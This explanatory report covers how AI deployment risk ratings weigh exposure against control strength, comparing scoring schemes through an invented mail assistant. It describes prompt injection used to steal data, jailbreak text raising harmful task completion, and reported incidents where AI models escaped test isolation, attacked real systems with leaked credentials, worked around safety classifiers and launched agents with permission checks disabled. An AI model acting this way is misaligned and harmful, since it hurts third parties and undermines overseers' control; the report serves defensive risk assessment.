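# Exposure and control strength in AI deployment risk ratings

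## What a deployment risk rating measures

A deployment risk rating estimates how dangerous it is to put a particular AI system into use. It can be a number, a band such as "low" or "high", or a position on a chart. It covers the whole installation: the model, the tools and data connected to it, the people who can use it, and the protections around it. Srivastava (2026) justifies this scope in *R-BED*, a proposed and so far untested method for evaluating such installations, by noting that a language model with good benchmark scores may still have a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* similarly argues that two equally capable systems can attract different attacks and need different safeguards because their builders connected them to different things.

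A deployment risk rating is based on how much the system can do and access, and how well its protections work. Some raters report the two separately, and others combine them into a single figure. This choice affects how much of this information a reader can later recover from the rating.

### Who rates AI systems

The most obvious audience for a deployment risk rating is companies that need to compare AI agents (programs in which a language model plans its own steps and carries them out through software tools) before buying one. Adversa AI, which sells AI security, leads a scoring scheme for this purpose called the *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, or AIRQ. Buyers can use it to draw up shortlists, security teams to decide which agents to harden first, and agent vendors to find weak spots before their customers do. In the scheme's report on 100 agents, also titled *AI Risk Quadrant for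 Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) advise scoring every agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has configured it, because procurement staff approve the shipped version and security staff inherit the configured one.

Once an organisation has bought an AI system, someone has to decide whether to deploy it and with which protections. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, leaves both decisions to the deploying organisation and bases them on the potential harm. If a mistake would do little harm, the organisation may accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a governance framework for agents, assigns the work to a central team. The team estimates the risk that remains after the controls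 and adds further measures if that risk is too high.

Developers rate their own models before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Under that policy, assessors can weigh how much the mitigations have reduced the risk, how likely someone is to bypass them, how widely the developer will deploy the model, and what other public models already offer.

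Governments also rate AI systems. In Canada, Treasury Board rules require departments that automate administrative decisions to use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Sixty-five questions about risk produce a raw impact score, and 41 more produce a mitigation score. The project's impact level, from I to IV, then determines which safeguards the department must adopt, and adopting them does not lower the level. Agencies that follow the Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance rate each AI use case by likelihood and consequence in several categories, then use the highest category rating as the overall rating.

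### Exposure, controls and the risk that remains

Exposure is what an AI system can do and reach, and therefore how it could be attacked or cause harm, before accounting for any controls. It grows with the capability of the model or agent, such as the ability to write working code. It also grows with access, which covers both the data, tools, credentials and networks the deployed system can use and the people who can use the system.

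Exposure has two parts. The attack surface is the set of routes by which an adversary can influence or misuse the system. The blast radius is the most harm the system could plausibly do if someone compromised it or it misbehaved. Accepting email from anyone enlarges the attack surface, and permission to delete files enlarges the blast radius. Web browsing tends to enlarge both, because a page can contain hostile instructions and a web request can leak private data. GARP, an association of risk managers, urges organisations to map the blast radius of every AI integration before they deploy it, starting with the systems each tool connects to and the decisions it influences.

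A control is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, more often call it a "safeguard" or "mitigation". Control strength is how well a control works against the attackers or failures it will face, as shown by evidence. A filter that is documented but not in use, or that nobody has tested against a determined attacker, may have very little control strength.

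Inherent risk is the risk before a rater counts the controls, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Raters disagree about which controls to exclude when they rate inherent risk. The *Inherent Risk* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its wording from COSO, a body that publishes guidance on corporate risk management, and excludes every direct or focused action by management to alter the severity of the risk. Under the Australian Government guidance, raters assume that existing baseline controls stay in place and exclude only new ones. An assessor following the Australian guidance would therefore rate a company's inherent risk with its ordinary spam filter in place, while one following COSO would rate it without the filter. The same system could then have two different inherent ratings, both correct. The practical remedy is to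 define inherent risk as the risk before a specific set of controls and to list those controls.

NIST's *residual risk* entry describes the risk left after an organisation applies its security measures, so a tester can assess it directly by attacking the system with its protections on. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) uses this approach for models and agents. A good result is useful, but on its own it doesn't show whether the attacks failed because the system had little worth attacking or because a control stopped them.

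### An invented mail assistant

Suppose a company installs a mail assistant that reads 10,000 messages a year from outside, searches the company's files for answers and sends mail. The numbers in this example are invented. One per cent of the messages are hostile and contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI system reads. The system may obey these instructions as if its user had given them. Five per cent of the hostile messages succeed, and each success costs the company $40,000.

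That makes 100 hostile messages a year, of which five succeed, and an expected loss of $200,000. If the company plans to add controls, $200,000 is the inherent risk with respect to those controls, and the expected loss with them in place is the residual risk.

The assistant has access to private data, receives untrusted input and can send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker can therefore steal a confidential file through this one system by sending an ordinary email that tells the assistant to find the file and send it back. An average such as $200,000 also doesn't show the worst case. Srivastava warns that expected loss can be small while a severe outcome remains possible. The assistant's blast radius depends on everything it can search, which could be worth far more than $40,000 if one message extracted all of it.

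### Two systems with the same residual rating

One system is a chatbot that answers questions in text, has no tools, and has a content filter that screens its answers. Another is an agent with full command-line access, so it can run any command a person at the keyboard could, including commands to read and delete files, install software, and contact other machines. The agent works inside a strong sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps those commands away from real files and networks. A rater who takes these controls into account might rate both systems low risk, and both ratings might be right.

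In an invented example, a chatbot would cause $4,000 of damage a year without its filter, and the filter prevents half of that. An agent would cause $2 million of damage a year without its sandbox, and the sandbox prevents 99.9% of it. Both systems have a residual risk of $2,000 a year.

If the chatbot's filter stops working, the expected loss doubles to $4,000. Users see answers the filter should have blocked, but in most cases a person would still have to act on an answer before it caused harm. If the sandbox stops working, the expected loss rises a thousandfold, and no person has to act because the agent runs the commands itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that a chatbot that refuses to write malware is safer than an agent that refuses to describe malware but will run a command that downloads and starts it.

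If the sandbox prevents 99.8% of the damage instead of 99.9%, the agent's residual risk doubles, the same proportional change as losing the chatbot's filter altogether. Such a small difference is hard to measure. By Srivastava's figures, a tester needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a control fails less than once in a thousand attempts. By the same formula, five clean trials are enough to show that it fails less than half the time. The agent's "low" therefore rests on far more evidence than the chatbot's, and someone has to keep that evidence current. To account for this, Srivastava's method lets a strong control change the residual risk but not the inherent classification.

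Isolation does fail in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

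Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. One incident dates from January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest. Anyone who rated those tests in the spring would have credited them with isolation they did not have.

### Three sources of harm

Controls also have to match the source of the harm. An outsider can manipulate the system, a user can misuse it, or the system can act badly with nobody prompting it to. In the case of the mail assistant, a stranger could send an invoice containing hidden instructions to forward the payroll file. An employee could have the assistant collect colleagues' personal details and write convincing fraudulent letters to them. Or an honest employee could ask it to send a customer "the latest contract", and it could pick the wrong file and send another customer's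 terms.

Researchers who build tests for agents have arrived at much the same division. *JANUS* (2026), a project on foreseeing risks in long agent tasks, sorts unsafe behaviour by whether it originates with the user, the environment or the agent. The agent-originated cases include wrong assumptions, overlooked dependencies and overly literal readings of instructions, none of which involves malice.

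The term "attack surface" best fits threats from outside attackers. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines it as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. AIRQ also defines both halves of exposure in terms of an attacker. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes attack surface as how easily someone can compromise the agent, and blast radius as how much damage a compromised agent can cause. One of AIRQ's ten attack-surface factors, with 8% of the weight, does consider the agent's own conduct. It covers the agent's reasoning and includes a check on alignment (whether the agent's goals match its operator's).

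Someone can misuse a system without compromising it. The employee who wants fraudulent letters logs in with a valid password, and the assistant writes them. Closing every route by which outsiders reach the assistant would not reduce this risk, which depends on who may use the system, what it can do and whether it refuses harmful requests. Refusals can be unreliable. In one test described in the survey of agent benchmarks, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 48–55% of the harmful tasks when it had tools, and 73% when testers added a standard text designed to defeat its refusals.

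Some security tests for agents treat a malicious user as an attacker. *AgentCanary* (2026), for example, classifies harmful requests as direct prompt injection. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers hostile data, deliberately planted backdoors and uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives, but it asks respondents to leave out the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, which NIST treats in separate guidance. That is a reasonable way to divide work between documents, but a company that copied this scope into its only risk rating would leave such misuse unrated.

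Misuse also complicates the comparison between the chatbot and the agent. A chatbot without tools has low exposure only if people can't do much damage by misusing its answers. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, a blast radius counted in files and credentials would still be close to zero, because the harm happens outside the system, through the person who uses the answers.

Unprompted harm is the hardest of these to find clear examples of. Anthropic's incidents come close, because no outsider had hijacked the models and no user wanted real companies attacked. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the exercise included it. But the evaluators had given all the models a hacking exercise,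 and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are better evidence that a system can go well beyond its instructions than that it will attack someone unprompted.

Srivastava also includes harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended. For example, the mail assistant might answer every customer's product questions promptly and accurately, using a price list that the company should never have put in the shared folder. Testing whether the assistant works correctly would not reveal the problem.

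Blast radius applies to these other cases better than attack surface does, at least where the harm comes through the system's own actions. The damage is limited by which files the assistant can open and which addresses it can write to, whether the cause is a stranger, an employee or the assistant's own error. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), on AI systems that escape human control, accordingly recommends restricting what a system can do and has permission to do, to reduce both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

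The $200,000 estimate for the mail assistant is narrower because it covers only hostile messages from outside. A filter that halved the success rate of those messages would reduce the estimate to $100,000 a year, but the assistant would still be just as likely to send a customer the wrong contract.

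## Measuring exposure

The $200,000 estimate for the mail assistant depends on knowing how many hostile messages arrive and how often they succeed. Few organisations have these figures when they decide whether to deploy a system. But they can list what the system accepts, what it can open and what it can do. Most exposure scores are weighted lists of this kind, a method that comes from ordinary software security.

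### Counting attack opportunities in software

Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, wanted a way to tell whether one version of Windows was safer than another. He counted opportunities for attack rather than known bugs. A bug count leaves out the bugs nobody has found and treats a minor flaw like a serious one. Howard picked 17 kinds of feature that attackers tend to exploit, such as guest accounts and files that anyone may change, gave each instance a weight, and called the sum the Relative Attack Surface Quotient.

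*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) added three more features and showed how to calculate the score. An open socket, a point where a program listens for network traffic, counts 1.0. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so one service can add up to 2.1. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3, which fell to 395.4 after the researchers followed a security checklist that disabled services and removed unneeded accounts. The same exercise lowered the score for Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines locked down in this way had escaped the Code Red worm, which fits their lower scores, but one well-known worm is weak evidence that the score predicts attacks.

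The quotient only supports comparisons between similar systems on the same list of features. Howard and colleagues also concede that simply adding up the features' scores misses interactions between them. For example, a socket counts 1.0 whether the program behind it runs as an administrator or as an ordinary user, though an attacker gains much more by compromising the first.

Manadhata and Wing later developed a metric that deals with part of this problem. *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explains that it covers methods (functions that an outsider can call), channels (connections that carry traffic) and data items such as files, each weighted by the ratio of its damage potential to the effort an attacker needs to use it. For a method, damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and effort depends on the access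 rights the attacker must first obtain. With invented values, a method that runs with full privileges might have a damage potential of 5. Its ratio would be 5 if anyone can call it (an effort of 1) and 1 if only an administrator can (an effort of 5). Manadhata and Wing's attack surface therefore already includes some of the blast radius.

Reducing a system's attack surface does not always make it safer. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the example of uninstalling security software, which removes code that attackers could target but may not make the machine more secure. The survey also discusses a variant that counts only the routes attackers have actually used. This works for studying past incidents, but it misses routes that attackers may start using later.

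### The ten factors in AIVSS

Sockets and guest accounts are poor measures of exposure for an AI agent that takes instructions in plain English. OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes software security guidance, has drawn up a different list for agents in version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). A rater starts with the severity of one technical flaw on CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use, and then scores ten features of the agent that contains the flaw. OWASP reasons that a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

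Each factor scores 0 if the feature is absent, 0.5 if it is limited and 1 if it is fully present. To score the mail assistant, we also assume that it sends replies without approval, works alone under one fixed account, remembers only the thread it is answering, and keeps a log of its searches and messages.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Mail assistant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting in live systems without a person's approval | 1 | Sends real mail with no approval step |
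| Tools | Broad, high-authority tools, such as control of cloud systems | 0.5 | Reads files and sends mail, but runs no other system |
| Language | Plain-language text directly drives tools and planning | 1 | A sentence in a message can start a search or a reply |
| Context | Broad signals from the surroundings drive decisions | 1 | Incoming mail and company files shape what it sends |
| Non-determinism | High variance with weak guardrails | 1 | The same message can produce different replies, and no guardrails limit them |
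| Opacity | Nobody can trace why the agent acted | 0.5 | The log holds its actions but not its reasons |
| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 0.5 | Remembers the current thread only |
| Identity | The agent can take on other roles as it runs | 0 | One fixed account |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | The agent can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0 | Fixed configuration |

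The total is 5.5 out of 10. In the AIVSS formula, the rater takes the gap between the flaw's own severity and the maximum of 10, and the total determines how much of that gap to add to the severity.

Some of these scores are debatable. The half point for tools is meant for tools with a heavily restricted scope. An assistant that can email any address doesn't fit that description well, though it has far less power than one that controls a cloud system. OWASP's worked examples also apply the rubric loosely. In one, a public relations agent gets a full point for self-modification because it retrieves text from a database that an employee has poisoned. A rater following that example could also give the mail assistant a full point for self-modification, since it retrieves text from company files, and the total would then be 6.5.

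OWASP warns users not to average finished AIVSS scores, because the scores rank risks but don't measure the distance between them. The same objection applies to adding up the factors, since half a point for short-term memory may not represent as much danger as half a point for a patchy log.

A bigger limitation is that none of the ten factors covers who writes the input or how sensitive the data is. The assistant would still score 5.5 if it read mail only from colleagues, or if the only files it could search were public brochures. In AIVSS, both can affect the rating only through the severity score of the particular flaw, so the factor total does not measure exposure by itself. OWASP recognizes that an emailed instruction can make an agent send back private data, and in one of its scenarios the agent also deletes the original message.

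### Consequences, routes and actions

Data and permissions get more attention in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), which companies can use to rate AI vendors. It starts from the worst that could happen if a system made a mistake or someone misused it, and it has four factors:

- **System criticality** is how much the organisation depends on the system, and whether there is a workable fallback.
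- **Autonomy** is how far the system can act without human approval.
- **Access permissions** cover what it can read, change, run or delegate.
- **Impact radius** is the most harm one bad event could plausibly cause, including damage that spreads to other systems.

CBRA multiplies the four scores. The text describes a five-point scale for each, but the printed scale and the examples run from 1 to 3. One example, an agent that changes access policies in live systems, scores 3, 2, 3 and 3 for a stated total of 48, although the product is 54. The Alliance advises raters to keep the four separate scores because two vendors with the same total can have very different weaknesses. Keeping them also lets raters catch errors like this one.

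The Alliance's examples of low-risk AI include an agent that sorts a user's inbox and drafts replies, on the grounds that the user would probably notice a bad draft. The mail assistant is similar but sends its replies, so a hostile message can succeed without anyone having to miss a mistake. CBRA treats the ability to move data between trust zones as a sign of high permissions, and the assistant does this whenever it puts material from a company file into a reply to an outsider.

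AIRQ, the Adversa AI-led scheme for comparing agents, scores attack routes separately from the damage an attack could cause. It rates each of ten attack-surface factors from 0 to 4. Tool execution has the largest weight (15%), followed by external data (14%), user input (12%), and memory and orchestration (10% each). Reasoning, planning, communication between agents and configuration have 8% each, and output processing has 7%.

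Raters then raise a factor's score by up to two points, to a maximum of 5, if someone has published evidence of an attack on that specific product. A theoretical attack adds half a point and a documented real-world incident adds two. A lack of published attacks never lowers the score. This keeps vendors from getting credit for obscurity, but it also means that of two identical agents, the one researchers have studied more will tend to get a higher score.

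AIRQ's blast radius has six factors. Code execution and network access carry 20% each, and file access, credentials, autonomous action and deployment access carry 15% each. These factors suit coding agents better than office assistants. The mail assistant runs no code, holds no credentials beyond its own account and deploys nothing, so it scores 0 on those three factors. It scores 4 for autonomous action, because nobody can approve or stop a reply, and 1 for file access, the level for read-only access. Its blast radius is 1.9 out of 10 if the rater doesn't count sending mail as network access, or 3.4 if the rater counts it as unrestricted outbound access, which is level 3. Both figures seem low for a system that could leak any confidential file it can find. The file access factor measures whether an agent can read or write files and how much of the file system it can reach, but not what the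 files contain.

GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, assesses exposure by the actions an agent can take. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee, defines a capability as something an agent can do on its own with the tools and resources it has. This definition combines capability with some of what this report counts as access. The framework groups capabilities into cognitive ones such as planning, interaction ones such as making business transactions, and operational ones such as running code.

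Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to a list of tools because the two don't match one to one. Several competing products let an agent search the web, while a single connector to the code-hosting service GitHub can let an agent both read and change code. Rules for each tool would also soon go out of date. Capabilities are easier for non-specialists to understand, which matters if the person who knows the business has to judge the risk.

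For the mail assistant, the relevant capabilities include managing files and what the framework calls official communication, which means publishing, without human oversight, messages that formally represent the organisation. For each capability, the assessor writes a risk that describes how it could fail and what harm would result. For example, an outsider might manipulate the file search to obtain personal data, or the assistant might send a customer the wrong contract without being attacked. This produces a register of risks instead of a score, which makes it harder to rank two agents, but the register covers accidents that a list of attack routes would miss.

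### The lethal trifecta

The mail assistant's worst problem comes from a combination of features. As Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a language model receives its user's request and the material it is reading as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the material. The other two parts of the trifecta, access to private data and a way to send data out, let an attacker use that weakness to steal data. Each part is much less useful to a thief alone, because an assistant can't leak private files if it can't read them or has no way to send them.

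Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Vendors usually fixed the problem by closing the outgoing channel. Such channels are easy to overlook, because an agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's website or by showing the user a link to click. The three parts can also sit inside a single tool, so counting tools does not show whether an agent has all three. GitHub's connector, for example, let agents read public reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish proposed changes.

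A weighted average understates this risk. Suppose an agent scores the maximum of 4 on AIRQ's factors for external data, tool execution and output processing, roughly one for each part of the trifecta, and 0 on the other seven. Those three factors carry 36% of the weight, so the weighted total is 1.44 out of a possible 5, or 2.9 on the ten-point scale, which falls in AIRQ's low-risk band. The zeros lower the average even though an attacker doesn't need any of the missing features to steal data.

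Adversa AI therefore gives any agent with all three parts of the trifecta an attack-surface score of at least 4.8, regardless of how good its protections are. This minimum also makes the score fall more when someone removes one of the three capabilities. Removing the example agent's outgoing channel, which would stop the theft, lowers its score from 4.8 to 2.3, compared with a drop of only about 0.6 without the minimum.

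The minimum of 4.8 is a convention. An earlier version of AIRQ used 6.0, and Adversa AI rescaled it when the maximum for each factor rose from 4 to 5. The minimum is also rather lenient, because 4.8 is still in AIRQ's medium band and just below 5, where AIRQ classes an agent as having a large attack surface.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has a stricter rule against averaging. It scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. The mail assistant would probably land there because it can send data outside the company. But the rule can miss a dangerous combination of moderate scores. An agent with confidential (but not regulated) data and several controlled ways to send it out scores 2 on both dimensions. None of the twelve dimensions covers whether outsiders can write what the agent reads,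 so the agent can have the whole trifecta and still stay in the medium tier if its other scores are also 2 or less.

One alternative to such rules is to attack the system and measure what happens. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) does this for the AI agent OpenClaw by giving each interface i a value and adding them up:

A = Σ Pᵢ · Iᵢ · γᵢ · λᵢ

Here P is the measured probability that an attacker with specified abilities succeeds, I is the importance of the affected resources, γ is how much extra privilege the attacker gains, and λ is how long the opening lasts. The analysis also tracks whether A rises faster than the agent's capabilities. This can happen when a new connection opens several attack paths at once, such as when an assistant that already reads strangers' messages and private files is also allowed to send mail. The drawback is that the method requires a lot of testing,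 because the probabilities have to come from real attempts against the configuration in use.

### Checking what a system can reach

All of these methods need correct information about access. AIRQ relies on public documentation of each agent's default settings. This is a practical way to compare 100 products, but the documentation may not match a live installation. Anthropic's test environments show how far the two can differ.

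On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three of the four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems. These took place in six of the runs. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environments, had believed the models were cut off from the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

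The first review was incomplete because the AI agent used to search the records missed some runs that had internet access. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the January incident was among them, and staff found these runs only while gathering records for an outside investigator. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

The models' statements about whether their surroundings were real could not replace a check. In July Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it considered that claim too strong, because the only evidence was what the models had written. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, but it kept attacking in reruns where researchers had made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the evidence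 was unambiguous. An internal research model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it had access to a replica of the whole internet. It later corrected this conclusion and stopped.

An incorrect entry for network access would have made little difference to a score like AIRQ's, where moving from no network to unrestricted access adds between 1.5 and 2 points to a ten-point blast radius. AIRQ is for commercial products and nobody used it to rate these tests, but this is another case where an average understates the most important fact. In the tests, network access determined whether the models could harm anyone outside the exercise. Anthropic also notes that a test environment full of fictional targets can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. An inventory of the contents would have missed the danger, which came from putting a capable attacker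 there.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment. The company now wants evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself look for a way out under close supervision. The second test matters because OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, which a review of the settings might well have missed. Configuration errors also don't seem to be rare. When Anthropic examined its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

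The equivalent check for the mail assistant is fairly simple. If the design document limits its searches to the customer service folder, an administrator can log in with the assistant's account and list every file that opens. The administrator can also place a harmless marked file in a folder that should be off limits and ask the assistant to find it, and check whether a test message reaches an outside address. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise tells raters to list the accounts, permissions and access tokens a vendor uses and then find out what these give access to. It recommends scoring again at renewal and after any material change.

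Such a check might reveal that an old group permission also gives access to the payroll folder. The assistant's AIVSS factors would still add up to 5.5, but the company would know that one successful message could expose every employee's salary.

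## Measuring control strength

Suppose the company finds the payroll folder open and responds by buying a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions. The vendor advertises that the filter blocks prompt injection. How much the filter protects the company depends on whether anyone has installed it, whether it scans every route by which instructions can arrive, how often it stops an attacker who is trying to get past it, and whether it stays on.

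A control can do well on three of these questions and fail on the fourth. For example, a filter may catch every hostile sentence in the text of a message but offer no protection against one in an attached PDF, or an administrator may have switched off a filter that works perfectly. Rating schemes tend to be best at establishing that a control exists, because a rater can usually do that by reading documents, while the other questions require tests and records.

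### Scoring controls from documents

AIRQ scores five types of control from 0 to 3, where 0 means that the agent has no such control.

| Control type | What earns 1 | What earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrails | Basic filtering for obvious attacks | Several layers of checks, with trusted instructions kept apart from other text |
| Execution isolation | A container that someone has escaped from, or that leaves the network open | An operating-system sandbox with limited files and a network closed by default |
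| Action controls | Approval steps with gaps or an easy bypass | Mandatory, detailed permissions that forbid everything else |
| Output guardrails | Basic checks on content and format | Several layers of checks, plus a record of where content came from |
| Monitoring | Logs that nobody actively watches | A full audit trail, with automatic detection of odd behaviour and automatic response |

The maximum is 15 points, and AIRQ treats 7 as adequate. The mail assistant's only control so far is its log, which is worth 1 point. A filter that detects injections and validates input would add 2 points on the rubric alone.

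However, Adversa AI caps each score according to the quality of the evidence. Public evidence, such as published source code or research that tested the control, allows the full 3 points. Technical documentation from the vendor allows 2, and a control the rater can only infer from the agent's design gets at most 1. A vendor that advertises "advanced input filtering" without publishing test results or code gets at most 1 for it, so the mail filter would probably bring the assistant's total to 2 out of 15.

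Other rules cover controls that exist but may not be on. If a user can skip the approval step with a single command or click, the score for action controls can't exceed 1, however detailed the permissions are. The same cap applies if an "always allow" button permanently exempts a type of command, because the exemptions accumulate over time. Because AIRQ rates default settings, a sandbox that customers have to turn on gets no credit.

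These caps make it harder for vendors to get credit for marketing, but they don't require anyone to have attacked the control. An agent can score 3 for isolation because its sandbox code is public. Reading the code shows that the sandbox exists and how it should work, but not how often it fails.

In its report on 100 agents, Adversa AI based only 17% of the defence points it awarded on published research, inspectable code or documented compliance. The other 83% were for claimed defences that lacked public evidence. Isolation was among the hardest controls to verify, although it does a lot to limit the blast radius.

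Adversa AI scored documents rather than attacking the agents. The 83% figure therefore shows how little buyers can check, and some of those vendors may have excellent private test results. The report's estimate that sandboxing reduces residual risk by a factor of about 2.6 has the same limitation, because it compares calculated scores rather than actual break-ins.

AIVSS has only three levels of mitigation. A rater multiplies a flaw's score by 1.00 if mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. OWASP reserves "strong" for mitigations that are effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions. Where possible, they should also fail closed, which means the mail filter should hold messages back when it breaks. A mitigation with gaps, or one that nobody has tested against realistic attacks, is only partial. Raters have to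 assume 1.00 until they can demonstrate stronger mitigation.

This definition touches on all four questions, but OWASP doesn't specify how many attacks an "effective" mitigation has to stop. Two raters could disagree about whether a filter that stops half of them qualifies. Even a strong mitigation removes only a third of the score, because OWASP judges that no control can fully anticipate an agent's behaviour. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

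### Coverage, reliability and dependence

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, is a method for estimating security losses in money. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (January 2025) describes how controls affect those losses. It divides a control's performance into capability, coverage and reliability. Capability here means how well the control does its job where it applies. Coverage is the share of assets and threats it applies to, and reliability is how consistently it works when needed.

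Suppose the mail filter stops 90% of the attacks it scans that would otherwise succeed. It reads message text but not attachments, which carry a fifth of the attacks, and failed updates put it out of service for 5% of the year. If these figures are independent, the filter stops about 68% of the attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95). A company that relied on the 90% figure would expect successful attacks to fall from five a year to one every two years, at an average cost of $20,000 a year. It would instead get about 1.6 a year, costing $63,000. The gap could also widen, since attackers who learn that the filter ignores attachments can put all their instructions there.

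The FAIR Institute measures controls in different units depending on what they do. It measures a control that keeps attackers away by the percentage reduction in contact, and a control that resists attacks by the probability that it will resist one, which is related to what FAIR calls resistance strength. It measures monitoring by the time between reviews, which the rater should compare with how quickly an attack does damage.

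If someone reads the mail assistant's log every Friday, a file that an attacker steals on Monday will have been gone for four days by the time of the review. The review might prevent a second theft, but it can't prevent the first. Adversa AI found that 38% of the agents in its report could complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could respond. Those agents can still earn monitoring points on AIRQ's rubric.

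FAIR-CAM also describes how controls depend on each other. Detecting a theft requires a record of it, someone to review the record, and a way to tell the theft from normal activity. Even if the log captures every message the assistant sends, a reviewer who can recognise only half of the thefts will detect half at most. Detection is also of little use unless somebody can respond. To prevent a theft, it is enough to keep the attacker away, deter the attacker or resist the attack. However, a second filter adds little if it misses the same messages as the first.

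Some controls exist only to keep other controls working. The FAIR Institute calls them variance management controls, where a "variance" is any departure from how a control is supposed to operate. They can make variances less frequent, for instance by reducing the number of configuration changes, or make them shorter, which requires a way to notice the problem and a way to fix it. Anthropic's plan to verify the isolation of its test environments before every evaluation would be a control of this kind.

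AI agents can also interfere with their own controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during use inside Anthropic. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. The model was trying to finish its user's task, and such cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. At a rate of 0.01%, a system that produced a million outputs would still have 100 such cases. Anthropic knows about these cases because its separate monitoring did not depend on the model's cooperation.

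### What a test result can show

The most direct way to measure a control's strength is to attack the system with the control on and count how often the attacks succeed. The attack success rate is an estimate, and a small test gives a rough one.

Suppose the mail assistant's 5% success rate came from a test in which five out of 100 hostile messages succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With 100 hostile messages a year, the company should expect roughly 2 to 11 successes a year, costing between $66,000 and $450,000, a wide range around the $200,000 estimate. Ten times as many trials with the same success rate would narrow the interval to about 3.7% to 6.5%.

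Comparing results with the control on and off is harder still. Even if the filter really halved the success rate from 5% to 2.5%, a test with 100 messages in each condition might well produce four successes in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need to send roughly 900 messages per condition.

Even if none of 300 test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be near 1%, because a control that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of stopping all 300. If a mail filter that passed this test had a 1% failure rate and faced 100 independent attacks in its first year, it would have a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

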